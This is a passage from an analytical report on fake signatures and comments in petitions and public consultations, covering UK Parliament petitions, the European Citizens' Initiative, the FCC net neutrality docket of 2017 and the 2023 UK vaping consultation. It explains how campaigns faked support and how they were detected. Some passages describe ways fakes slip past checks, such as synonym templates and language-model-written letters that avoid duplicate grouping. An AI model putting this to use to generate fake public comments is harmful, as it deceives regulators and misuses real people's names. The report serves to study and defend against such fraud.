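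Officials responded less fully to requests for identity documents. They rejected one petition because it was unclear what new measures it called for, and another, UK Parliament's *Restore confidence in petition.parliament.uk by using ID verification*, because a similar petition already existed. Officials did not rule in either case that identity checks would fail, and the European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's petition scheme, has used identity numbers in some countries. But their replies stressed the need to balance making signing easy against discouraging dishonesty, and compared this to the balance struck by paper petitions, which require only an address and a signature.

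One petitioner on the UK Parliament site proposed replacing the confirmation email with a postcard, which the signatory would return at a cost of 58p. Officials objected that this would turn the system back into a paper one. Stamps for 100,000 fake signatures would cost £58,000, although a saboteur who wanted only three would spend £1.74. Many honest signatories would presumably not bother to return the postcard.

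### When the names are the point

An open letter can depend more than a petition does on who signs it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its influence came largely from its signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. False signatures soon appeared under well-known names, including Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he had not signed. The institute stopped displaying new signatures while its vetting caught up, and said that it had verified the names near the top of the list directly. One false signature in LeCun's name could damage such a letter more than thousands under invented names, and no check on IP addresses or signing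 patterns would have caught it. Asking the supposed signatory does catch this kind of forgery, and is practical when only a few dozen names matter.

### What a consultation could borrow

AI consultations resemble both cases. Officials may publish percentages, but they may also give special attention to a response from a professor or a company. For a response like that, contacting the named sender at an independently found address is much more useful than confirming the address given in the submission.

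A confirmation link would still be an easy improvement for consultations that accept responses by email, since senders can forge the address an email appears to come from. It would slow down anyone trying to enter thousands of responses, but it would do much less to protect the docket described earlier, which had 95 genuine comments. Under Parliament's two-per-address rule, an attacker could outnumber those comments with 96 fakes from 48 mailboxes. A patient person could open that many by hand, and the link would not show whether they belonged to different people.

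It is harder to establish that someone agrees with a consultation response than with a petition, because each response has its own text. An email that just asks the recipient to "confirm your submission" doesn't show them what somebody has written in their name. Organisers could include the whole response in the email, but the person who opens the link may still not be the person named in the response.

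Pattern checks also work best when many people take part. White's team could predict roughly how many signatures Bracknell should produce because so many people had signed elsewhere. Nobody can predict how many people in Bracknell will comment on a rule for auditing AI systems, and even four comments might be unusually many. Shared IP addresses can still be informative, as they were in the British vaping consultation.

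Quietly deleting suspected fakes would be the riskiest practice for an agency to copy. Wrongly removing one signature from a petition with 100,000 changes the total by only 0.001%, but an agency that wrongly deletes one comment may lose the only one that raises a serious objection, like the comment at issue in *Ohio v. EPA*. An agency that suspects a response is fake would do better to leave it out of any published percentage, keep it on file and still read the argument.

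## Identity documents and official registers: the European Citizens' Initiative

The European Citizens' Initiative lets EU citizens ask the European Commission to propose a new EU law, and it has the strictest petition check in wide use. National authorities check signatories' details against official records such as population registers. An invented person with a working email address can pass the UK Parliament's email check but would normally fail this one because no register lists them.

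### One million people, 27 sets of rules

An initiative needs a million signatures, officially known as statements of support. Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also requires the signatures to reach a minimum in at least a quarter of the member states, currently seven. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total number of seats. In June 2024, when the Parliament had 705 members, the minimum was 67,680 for Germany, which had 96 seats, and 4,230 for Malta, which had six. Anyone faking a whole initiative would therefore have to get fake signatures past at least seven national authorities.

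Signatories count towards the country of their nationality, wherever they live, and each country decides what its nationals must provide. According to the European Commission's *Summary of the rules*, nine countries, including Germany and France, ask for a full name, address and date of birth. The other eighteen, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, ask for a name and either a personal identification number or an identity document number. Citizens of 21 countries can sign with an eID instead, and the national login system then supplies their data. The eID option protects the count less than it could, because an attacker can choose the ordinary form.

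The form does not show that the named person agreed to sign. The European Commission's *The European Citizens’ Initiative Guidelines and Recommendations for Practical Implementation* (2024) tells national authorities that they need to check only whether the personal data are coherent, not "the will of signatories". Citizens should not normally have to answer a follow-up letter or email. Someone with other people's details can therefore sign for them, and those people may never find out.

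Those details are sometimes easy to get. Swedish personal identity numbers are largely public. In 2019 hackers took the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, including the personal numbers that Bulgarians use to sign initiatives. But the attacker still needs a different real person's details for every signature, which is a much tighter limit than needing a different mailbox.

A confirmation email would add little because population registers generally don't hold email addresses, so officials couldn't tell who had replied. A letter to the address in the register would reach the real person. The guidelines allow authorities to contact people when inconsistent data give reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and the signature then counts only if the person confirms it. But if an attacker submits accurate data, the authority will see no inconsistency.

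Registers also don't entirely prevent people from signing twice. A citizen of both France and Italy is allowed to sign only once, but each country's authority verifies only its own list. The French entry would have a birth date but no document number, and the Italian one the reverse, so even somebody with both lists would have trouble matching the two entries.

### Verifying a sample

National authorities have three months to verify the statements, and they may check a random sample instead of the whole list. Suppose a country receives 200,000 statements, and officials look up 1,000 of them and find that 850 are valid. Their best estimate is that 85 percent of the total, or 170,000, are valid. If p is the valid share in a sample of n statements, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

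p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With these numbers, the 95 percent confidence interval is 85 percent plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, or roughly 165,600 to 174,400 valid statements. If officials drew many such samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true number. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many lookups.

The guidelines tell authorities to give organisers the benefit of the doubt. A German government bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Europäischen Bürgerinitiative* (2022), proposed doing this by counting the upper end of the interval, which would be 174,400 in the example. Oddly, a smaller sample would then give a higher count for the same share of valid statements. If officials looked up only 100 statements and found 85 valid, the interval would widen to seven percentage points either side, and they would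 have to count 184,000. The Commission's guidelines ask for samples large enough to be accurate, and suggest sampling separately from batches that look less reliable.

Sampling is particularly bad at finding repeat signatures. Suppose 10,000 people in the example signed twice, making up 20,000 of the 200,000 entries. If the sample contains one entry in 200, the chance that it includes both of a given person's signatures is about one in 40,000. Officials who compared the sampled entries only with each other would probably find no repeats. If they searched the full list for each sampled name, they would find about 100 sampled entries that had a duplicate. The guidelines say that when officials find several signatures from one person, one should count, but officials can apply this rule only to the repeats they find.

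### "Stop Destroying Videogames"

The most closely watched recent test of these checks was the initiative "Stop Destroying Videogames". Some games stop working when the publisher shuts down its servers, and the initiative asked for a law requiring publishers to leave them playable. It grew out of Stop Killing Games, a campaign started by the YouTuber Ross Scott, and collected signatures from 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025.

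The initiative passed a million signatures in early July 2025, but Scott warned that many might be false. He told PC Gamer, in *Stop Killing Games surges past its goals*, that people had sent him screenshots of plans on 4chan and the chat service Discord to add fake ones. He acknowledged that this evidence was thin, saying "It could just be talk". He guessed that at least 600,000 signatures were genuine, perhaps 700,000, but said he was "in a complete fog".

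He also worried that supporters would see that the initiative had reached its target and not bother to sign. Opponents can therefore sabotage an initiative even though the authorities will reject their fake signatures. The fakes can push the visible total past a million, so that the campaign relaxes and then falls short when verification removes them. Scott's answer was to keep campaigning until the deadline. The Commission already advises organisers to collect significantly more than a million signatures.

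The Stop Destroying Videogames initiative collected 1,448,270 signatures, according to PC Gamer's *Final count for Stop Killing Games petition verifies 1.3 million*. The European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) reports that national authorities accepted 1,294,188 of these and that 24 countries reached their minimums. About 154,000 signatures, or 10.6 percent, failed. The accepted total is not necessarily exact, because it includes an estimate for any country that checked only a sample.

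Scott's guess implied that at least 300,000 of the first million signatures were fake. If these had used invented details, the authorities should have rejected roughly that many, but they rejected only about half that number over the whole year. Either there were far fewer fakes than he feared, or many of them used real people's details. The first explanation seems much more likely, because there was so little evidence of an attack, but the verified total doesn't rule out the second.

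The Commission's announcement did not give results by country. The organisers released the number of verified signatures for each country, and *Massive Support for Stop Killing Games as Petition Reaches 1.4M in EU*, published by the small gaming site Gaming Amigos, lists the number collected in each. The site's figures are unofficial and add up to 600 fewer than the reported total, so the rejection rates calculated from them are approximate.

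| Country | Details required with the name | Collected | Verified | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Address and birth date | 306,399 | 233,180 | 23.9% |
| France | Address and birth date | 173,146 | 145,289 | 16.1% |
| Poland | Identity number | 156,463 | 143,826 | 8.1% |
| Finland | Address and birth date | 59,368 | 54,538 | 8.1% |
| Spain | Identity document number | 127,456 | 121,616 | 4.6% |
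| Netherlands | Address and birth date | 93,938 | 90,413 | 3.8% |
| Sweden | Identity number | 73,244 | 71,158 | 2.8% |
| Ireland | Address and birth date | 36,753 | 36,073 | 1.9% |
| Belgium | Identity number | 32,081 | 31,846 | 0.7% |

A third of the signatures came from Germany and France, which account for two thirds of the rejections. Before either country had reported its results, PC Gamer covered an interim count in which only about 3 percent of signatures had been rejected.

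Addresses do not seem much more error-prone than identity numbers. Outside Germany and France, countries that ask for an address rejected 5.7 percent of signatures, and those that ask for a number rejected 5.3 percent. Ireland and Germany ask for the same details but had very different results, perhaps because they differ in how thoroughly they can check them. Germany's verification office exchanges data with local residents' registration offices, while Ireland has no central population register. A low rejection rate may therefore mean that the signatures were valid or that the check was weak.

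### Mistakes and fraud

Most of the rejected signatures could have come from honest people. A signatory may have moved since signing, entered a passport number where the form wanted an identity card number, or been a year too young. Germans living abroad who use the ordinary form must have registered their address with a German embassy or consulate, and some probably don't know this. Under the guidelines, authorities should overlook minor errors if nothing suggests fraud, and recheck automated rejections by hand if necessary.

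There is some evidence of fraud in earlier initiatives. According to the German bill, officials repeatedly had reason to believe that people had signed under false names on a considerable scale. The bill proposed fines of up to €100,000 for signing with invented details or another person's, and up to €50,000 for signing repeatedly with one's own. However, it predates the video game initiative by two years, so it can't explain why Germany rejected 73,000 of that initiative's signatures. The Commission encourages authorities to describe the problems they find when unusually many statements fail, but the published totals don't separate fraudulent signatures from those of people who have moved house.

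The distinction didn't affect this initiative's outcome, because it would still have had 294,000 more signatures than it needed even if every rejected one had been fraudulent. In its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI)* (2026), the European Commission concluded that the law its supporters wanted would be disproportionate, and offered to explore a voluntary code of conduct with the industry. An attacker who bought a million signatures would likewise have obtained only an examination and a formal reply.

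### The burden on honest signatories

Campaigners have long argued against collecting identity numbers. Democracy International, an organisation that promotes citizen participation, has supported activists who want their governments to drop the requirement, and citizens-initiative.eu, a campaign site, lists abolishing it among its proposed reforms. The final rules require the whole number, but the European Commission (2019) described a compromise in an earlier draft that asked for only the last four characters. Officials could still have compared these with the register, and they would have been much less useful to a thief.

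Finding out how many people give up when asked for a personal number would require counting abandoned forms. The signature totals allow only a crude comparison. Sweden, which requires the number, produced about 69 signatures per 10,000 residents, compared with 64 in Denmark, which requires an address and birth date. Poland, which requires a number, produced about 43, and Germany, which doesn't, about 37. If the question drove most people away, we would expect lower rates in Sweden and Poland than in Denmark and Germany. But countries differ in how much their residents care about video games and how used they are to giving out their number, and these differences could easily hide a loss of a tenth or even a quarter of signatures. People who play online games are also probably more comfortable with online forms than most.

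Some exclusions are easier to see because the rules state them. Citizens of Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Germany and Malta can sign at 16 and Greeks at 17, but citizens of other member states must be 18. Italians need a passport or identity card to sign, but French citizens don't. Six countries, including France and Ireland, had not yet enabled eID signing.

Collecting this information also creates legal duties. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)482* (2017) says that the EU's general data protection law applies to the organisers and the national authorities. They may not reuse signatories' data for unrelated purposes and must eventually destroy it. These precautions make sense because a stolen list would link people's identity numbers to their political views. An agency that asked for the same information in a consultation would need to store it separately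 from the comments, which agencies often publish and keep indefinitely.

### Companies, foreigners and anonymous witnesses

Registers work well for the European Citizens' Initiative because everyone supports the same text, and the right to sign depends on citizenship and age, which governments already record. In a consultation on AI, respondents submit different answers, and their right to take part does not depend on citizenship or age. In 2020 the Commission consulted on a white paper about regulating AI and received 1,215 responses. Only 406 came from individual citizens, and about 8 percent of those were not EU citizens. The initiative's check could have covered roughly 370 respondents, fewer than a third. The rest included companies, universities, public authorities, campaign groups and trade unions.

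Organisations have their own official registers, but a company's registration number is usually public, so anyone can copy it into a form. A match shows only that the company exists, and an official would still have to ask the company whether it sent the response. A computer scientist in Toronto may know more about a proposed testing rule than most EU citizens, but appears in no EU population register. A worker who has seen an employer's hiring software reject disabled applicants may be willing to describe it only anonymously, so asking for a passport number could deprive the Commission of some of its most useful evidence.

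The Commission asks for much less on "Have your say", its website for public consultations. Respondents need an account, which they can open with a name and a working email address. They state their country and what kind of respondent they are, and organisations can add their number in the EU's register of lobbyists. Individuals don't have to provide an identity document, and can ask the Commission to publish their response without their name. The account is about as much evidence of identity as the UK Parliament's confirmation email.

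Supporters of the video game campaign encountered both systems in the same summer. Scott encouraged them to respond to the Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the consultation would run from 17 July to 24 October 2025. A Polish supporter had to give her national identity number to add her signature to the initiative's 1.4 million, but needed only an email account to send the Commission her own views in the consultation.

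This difference is reasonable if officials read the consultation for its arguments. It is harder to defend when they publish percentages for citizens, companies or individual countries, because respondents choose those categories themselves. In a typical AI consultation, someone who controls 50 email accounts could submit most of the responses attributed to Maltese citizens.

A partial remedy is to let people verify themselves voluntarily, with an existing eID or the EU Digital Identity Wallet (an app for proving personal details online), and to publish results for verified and unverified respondents separately. A large gap between the two groups would be a reason to investigate but not proof of fakery, since people willing to verify themselves may hold different opinions from those who are not.

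Sampling might also work for consultations, but with two difficulties. First, a sample can show that about 15 percent of entries are bad without showing which ones. That is enough to correct a petition's total, but an agency can't discard 15 percent of its comments at random. Second, without a register, officials would have to ask people whether they had sent their responses, and many wouldn't answer. Suppose officials contact 400 of 10,000 respondents, and 240 confirm, 20 deny sending anything and 140 don't reply. The fake share of the sample could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent, depending on how many of the 140 sent their responses, and this uncertainty is much greater than the sampling error. In a docket with 95 comments, officials could at least contact everybody who gave a name.

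## Comments filed under real people's names: the FCC net neutrality docket of 2017

Checking names against a register can catch people who don't exist, but it can't show whether a real person agreed to the use of their name. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, received millions of fake comments in a single docket, some under invented names and others under the names of real people who hadn't agreed to it.

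In 2017, the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, wanted to repeal the Obama-era net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the subject, up from nearly four million in 2014. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General: broadband industry is behind fake FCC comments*. More than 8.5 million of the fake comments came from an industry campaign for repeal, and a student who wanted to keep the rules filed another 7.7 million. Investigators could not trace a further 1.6 million that also supported the rules, many of which gave foreign addresses.

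*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* gives the Attorney General's total for false identities as 9.3 million. That is exactly the sum of the student's comments and the untraced ones, so the total seems to exclude the industry's.

### Copied names and invented names

Broadband for America, a trade group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, paid for the industry campaign. It needed one because repeal was unpopular. Williams (2021), in *Millions of fake comments give a glimpse of the telecom industry's dark lobbying machine*, reports that 75 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats opposed repeal. The group hoped the campaign would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover".

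It hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), these companies were supposed to attract commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead they copied names and addresses they had bought or collected months or years earlier, and said these people had agreed to take part.

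BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one part of the operation. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired a second company, which in turn hired LCX Digital, a small advertising firm in California. LCX claimed that its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from stolen records posted online in 2016. Most of the rest came from a list it had supplied for another FCC proceeding a year earlier. Investigators found that the organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, and did not charge them.

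TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021) reports that the student, a 19-year-old in California, used a website that generates fake names and a disposable email service, without needing contractors. In *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*, the consulting firm Emprata counted 7,569,190 copies of a single sentence supporting the rules. It also found about 7.75 million comments with addresses from FakeMailGenerator.com, a disposable email service. Emprata didn't know who had sent them, but the numbers closely fit the student's operation.

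### What 49 cents bought

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its 8.5 million fake comments:

$4,200,000 / 8,500,000 ≈ $0.49 per comment

Very little of this money can have paid for writing. Emprata found 8,595,668 comments in favour of repeal but only 24,348 different texts, of which 23,309 appeared once. The other 1,039 appeared about 8,250 times each on average. If a copywriter had charged $50 for each of those 1,039 texts, the bill would have been about $52,000, or 0.6 cents per comment. The other 48 cents went on names, the consent that was supposed to come with them, and the contractors' profits.

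An attacker could pay much less than 49 cents per comment, since LCX took most of its names from a file that anyone could download and the student got names from a free generator. The industry paid for what looked like real support, and its contractors kept the difference between the price and their costs. Even at 49 cents, outnumbering the 95 genuine comments in the small AI docket described earlier would cost $47, and outnumbering the roughly 10,000 responses on the AI Action Plan would cost about $4,900.

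AI-generated text would therefore have saved the industry almost nothing, since its text was already cheap, but it would have let the industry vary the letters. Having people write 8.5 million different letters at $5 each would have cost $42.5 million, ten times the whole campaign's budget. At a tenth of a cent each, a language model could write them for $8,500, so an attacker no longer has to reuse a letter 8,250 times to keep the price down.

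Penalties raise the cost of an attack if the attacker expects to pay them. In 2021 three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. They were responsible for about 5.4 million comments, nearly all fraudulent, so the penalty was roughly 81 cents per comment. In 2023 LCX and two other firms, Lead ID and Ifficient, settled for $615,000, which Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized as far too small. According to The Independent, LCX and Lead ID had each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, and Ifficient had supplied more than 840,000. The settlement came six years after the comments were filed and amounted to about 16 cents per response, a risk that a contractor selling comments for 49 cents each might well accept.

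### How repeated wording exposed the campaigns

Near-duplicate grouping usually begins by finding exact copies. A program gives every text a short numerical fingerprint, and texts with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical. The data scientist Jeff Kao used this method in HackerNoon's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017) to reduce 22 million comments to 2,955,182 different texts.

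Many of those texts still differed by only a few words. One common way to find them is cosine similarity, which compares how often each word or character appears in two comments. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of item i in comments a and b, the score is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

"Protect net neutrality now" and "Please protect net neutrality" have four words each and share three, so they score 3 / (2 × 2), or 0.75. Two comments that use the same words the same number of times score 1, even if the words are in a different order.

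The Pew Research Center study *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017) found that only 6 percent of the comments were unique and that the seven most common texts made up 38 percent of the docket. It counted comments as the same if their similarity score was at least 0.95. Two versions of a letter with the sentences in a different order scored 0.98 and matched. Two very short comments did not match when one had an extra sentence, because that sentence made up so much of the text.

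The sentence that Emprata counted 7.57 million times isn't among those seven, most likely because each copy ended with a different name. In so short a comment, the name is a large share of the text, so the differences would have split the copies into many small groups. Emprata listed the sentence with the word "name" in place of the signature.

Comparing every pair among 21.7 million comments would take about 235 trillion comparisons. Spangher and colleagues grouped their 42.3 million comments with a faster method called MinHash. In its usual form, the program cuts each comment into short overlapping runs of words, turns each run into a number with a scrambling formula, and keeps only the smallest number. If A and B are the sets of runs in two comments, the chance that their smallest numbers match is

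|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the share of all their runs that the two comments have in common. The program repeats this with, say, 100 different formulas. If 80 of the smallest numbers match, the comments overlap by about 80 percent. It can then look up comments with matching numbers and ignore the other pairs.

One campaign for repeal tried to avoid this kind of detection. It used mail merge, which fills gaps in a template, to swap synonyms in every sentence. One comment praised a policy that "functioned supremely well", and another praised a system that "functioned fabulously smoothly". A template with 13 gaps and three choices for each can produce 3¹³, or 1,594,323, different letters.

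Kao found 1.3 million of these letters by grouping comments by meaning. His software represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and averaged the lists across each comment. Swapping a word for its synonym hardly changed the average, so the letters ended up in one cluster. When he lined them up, he could see that they followed the same template.

When a language model writes each letter separately, the letters have no shared template. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) contrasted the search-and-replace methods behind most of the 2017 fakes with machine-learning tools that could vary a comment endlessly, and today's models do this easily. They can reorder the arguments, leave some out, and write as a retired teacher in one letter and a café owner in the next. Such letters have few phrases in common, so MinHash would not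 group them. Grouping by meaning might still catch them, but it would also catch honest people who held the same opinion, and sharing an opinion is not evidence of fraud.

Repeated wording did not prove fraud. The most common text in the Pew study, with 2.8 million copies, came from a form on battleforthenet.com, a campaign site that invited people to send it. Repetition mainly helped investigators decide where to look. Some of the best evidence came from the names, as when investigators traced LCX's list to the stolen records. That comparison would work just as well if every comment were worded differently.

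### What the FCC accepted

The FCC's comment form was supposed to check that each email address worked, but Hitlin and colleagues could confirm that it had done so for only 3 percent of the comments. Ten percent had no email address, and 9,190 comments had an address without an @ sign. The system accepted 7,513 comments from example@example.com and nearly 17,000 from a commenter called "Net Neutrality".

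The FCC also accepted comments in bulk. On 19 July, 475,482 comments arrived within one second, almost all of them versions of the text from battleforthenet.com. This may have been a campaign delivering comments it had collected, although it looks like an attack. The Hill's *Study: FCC net neutrality comments rife with fake users, duplicate messages* quotes a campaigner who pointed out that the FCC had encouraged groups to upload comments in batches.

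Bulk filing makes any check on the public form much less useful, because whoever uploads a batch never sees the form. The FCC could have asked organisers for proof of consent, but lead generators were already selling made-up consent, so it would have had to contact a sample of the people in each batch to confirm that they had agreed.

### Which petition checks would have helped

A confirmation email for every comment, including those submitted in batches, would have stopped most of the industry's fakes, because the links would have gone to people who had never heard of the campaign and few would have clicked. The lead generators could have entered their own addresses instead, but they would have needed millions of mailboxes. The student already had a supply of temporary mailboxes and could have used a script to open the links.

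The UK Parliament's practice of blocking disposable email domains would have worked better against the student. FakeMailGenerator.com offered only ten domains, so blocking those ten would have stopped the 7.75 million comments that used them. The fix would have been temporary, since other services use random domains that are much harder to list. Parliament's comparison of signatures by constituency would probably have missed the student. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) found no particular geographic pattern in the comments it mapped, and concluded that location alone did not seem to reveal which comments were fake.

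An IP check might have caught the student if all 7.7 million comments came from a few connections. It would also have flagged uploads by the contractors and by every honest group that filed in bulk.

If solving a captcha cost a tenth of a cent, putting one on the form would have cost the student $7,700 for 7.7 million comments, which is a lot for most students. It would have added about $8,500 to the industry's $4.2 million, or nothing if the industry's contractors filed in bulk instead of through the form.

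Checking names and addresses against a register would have done the most harm, because it would have rejected the student's invented people while passing many of the real identities the industry had copied. Emprata tested a large sample of postal addresses and found that 84 percent of those on comments for repeal were valid, compared with 68 percent of those on comments against. An official who took a valid address as a sign that a comment was genuine would have wrongly trusted the comments for repeal more. Requiring an identity number as well would have stopped the lead generators only if their lists didn't include those numbers.

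An eID login that showed people the comment before they approved it would have stopped both operations. But millions of genuine supporters would also have had to log in, and many would surely not have bothered.

A check that catches only one kind of fake can make the totals less accurate, as Emprata's study shows. Of all the comments, 60 percent opposed repeal and 39 percent supported it. After removing the comments from FakeMailGenerator.com, Emprata found 61 percent in favour of repeal and 38 percent against. The filter was reasonable and the comments it removed were almost certainly fake, but the result was much further from the truth because the industry's 8.5 million fakes were still in the count. Broadband for America had paid for the study, and according to eWeek it publicised this result.

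### Asking the supposed commenters

Two groups of researchers checked more directly, by writing to people and asking whether they had commented. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies* (2017) reports that the Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 supposed commenters and 72 percent said they had not posted the comments in their names. Startup Policy Lab, a research group, emailed a random sample of 450,000 and quoted each person's comment in the message. Among those who replied, 88 percent of the supposed supporters of repeal said they hadn't sent the comment, compared with 4 percent of the supposed opponents.

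The 4 percent figure is badly misleading on its own. If the Attorney General was right that 9.3 million comments against repeal were fake, they made up about 70 percent of the 13.1 million on that side. The survey missed them because its percentages covered only people who replied to its emails, and invented people could not reply. Many of the emails to that side bounced, which was a sign of fakes.

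The 88 percent figure is more reliable, but few of the supposed supporters replied, and people who discover a false comment in their name may be more willing to reply than people who remember sending one. Kao, who worked on the survey, cautioned in HackerNoon's *We are uncovering more fake pro-repeal net neutrality comments* that the results were preliminary and that the method had not been fully described. The Attorney General's later findings strongly support the results. An agency that repeated the survey would need to report denials, bounced messages and non-replies separately.

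The problem extended beyond the FCC. Brookings' *Net neutrality debate exposes weaknesses of public comment system* reports that in a wider Wall Street Journal survey, 41 percent of 19,000 respondents said they had never submitted the comments filed in their names. Some of those comments were in dockets at the Department of Labor and the federal energy and consumer finance regulators.

### "Did not affect" the decision

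The FCC voted for repeal on 14 December 2017, after refusing requests to wait for an investigation. Decker reported in *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* that the final order dismissed concerns about comments under fake names because the FCC had not relied on those comments. In letters to senators, which the FCC (2018) published, Pai wrote that the agency did not decide by "merely tallying the comments", gave no extra weight to a comment because of who sent it, and had therefore never made people prove their identity. He said any false names "did not affect" its decision.

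The evidence mostly supports him. Taken at face value, most of the comments opposed repeal, and those that people wrote themselves opposed it overwhelmingly. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 from the roughly 800,000 comments that belonged to no campaign, and found three in favour of repeal. The FCC repealed the rules anyway, so it clearly wasn't following the count. It did engage with arguments and, unusually, cited individual comments by number. Spangher and colleagues describe earlier research by Cassandra Handan-Nader that recovered about 1,200 links between those citations and the comments. Using their own software, they also found many more responses that cited no particular comment.

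But the industry had paid for political cover, which the comments could provide even if no footnote cited them. It also sent half a million fake letters to members of Congress, who have more reason than a regulator to care how many constituents write to them. A year later, Pai himself used the fakes in a reply to Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who had opposed repeal. According to Fortune (2018), he pointed out that nearly eight million comments from disposable email addresses and half a million from Russian ones had supported her position, but in that passage he didn't mention the fakes on his own side.

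His defence also depended on the fakes being crude. The FCC could ignore them because they were slogans and form letters with no evidence. With a language model, a campaign could have invented a hundred small internet providers, each describing a rural network it had cancelled because of the rules. Those comments would have been much harder to dismiss, because the effect of the rules on investment was central to the case for repeal. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) makes the general point that a false name can deceive an agency, especially when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge.

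The people whose names the contractors used could do little about it. When they complained, the FCC invited them to file a statement in the docket, alongside the false comment. The Administrative Conference of the United States has since advised agencies to let people request that such comments be removed or made anonymous, even after the comment deadline. Members of Congress have also proposed laws on the subject. In 2025, a campaign aimed at Southern California's air regulator again used residents' names, this time with help from AI.

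## Bot responses caught by their IP addresses: the UK vaping consultation of 2023

Investigators who studied the fake comments sent to the FCC in 2017 could trace the copied names and write to the people they belonged to. The many bot responses to the UK's 2023 vaping consultation contained little except ticked boxes, so officials identified them mainly by their IP addresses.

The Department of Health and Social Care ran the consultation from 12 October to 6 December 2023. It asked whether to permanently ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards, and how to stop children vaping, for example by restricting disposable vapes. The UK Government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the department received 118,756 responses. The department judged that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them, and analysed the remaining 27,921.

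### How the bots gave themselves away

DHSC published only a few lines on how it told bots from people. The flagged responses contained data "incompatible with the survey flow" that somebody completing the form by hand would follow. Many were duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a few IP addresses.

Survey flow is the path a person takes through a form. A browser loads the form one page at a time, and some questions may appear only after a particular earlier answer. A script can skip the pages and send a finished set of answers straight to the server. If that set answers a question the sender would not have been shown, or omits a required answer, nobody can have produced it by hand. DHSC let people skip most questions but required everyone to declare any links to the tobacco industry, so a missing declaration would have been one sign of a script. The department has not said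 which inconsistencies it found.

The flagged responses were extremely repetitive. The consultation had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the industry's arguments. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the flagged responses for a short paper in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They found, Bot Mutiny reports, that 90,833 of the 90,835 answered only three questions. More than 99.9 percent of those disagreed with restricting disposable vapes, and 90,833 gave social media as where they had heard about the consultation.

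The three-question responses looked unusual because tens of thousands of them came from a few internet connections. One alone would have looked ordinary, since a real person who cares only about disposable vapes might well answer only those questions and leave.

A high frequency of responses is weaker evidence by itself, because a popular post can also send many real people to a form at once. *Attack of the bots* describes an online survey of men who have sex with men that received 13 responses in six months, then more than 500 in one hour after its link appeared on social media. The researchers found better evidence in the answers, where 24 respondents had described their feelings in the same words.

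### Reversing the result

Maani and Gilmore calculated that if DHSC had counted every response, 81.3 percent would have disagreed with restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the responses DHSC accepted, 79.6 percent agreed and 18 percent disagreed.

Those figures imply that about 26,700 of the accepted respondents answered this question. The formula given earlier for shifting a percentage then shows how many bots it would have taken to raise opposition from 18 percent to half:

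26,700 × (0.5 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 17,100

Whoever sent the bots used more than five times that number, which can only have made them easier to notice.

A DHSC spokesperson told the *Guardian* that its controls "worked effectively in this case". That seems right for disposable vapes. About 4,800 accepted responses disagreed with restrictions, and even if all of them came from bots that the department had missed, the real respondents would still have been overwhelmingly in favour. Bots could have created a false majority for restrictions only if the department had missed more than 16,000 bot responses supporting them.

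Other questions were much closer. On whether specialist vape shops should be exempt from limits on displaying vapes, 48.5 percent of respondents said yes and 46.1 percent said no. If nearly all the accepted respondents answered, the lead was about 670 responses. Someone could have produced that lead by sending twelve fake responses a day for the eight weeks of the consultation. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but twelve a day from a range of IP addresses would not have shown the high frequency that DHSC described.

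Maani told the *Guardian* that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The department's checks were of some use because they caught a crude attack, but, as with the signatures removed from UK petitions, nobody can tell from the number caught how many were missed. The department also published the signs it had relied on, so future attackers can read them.

### What outsiders could not check

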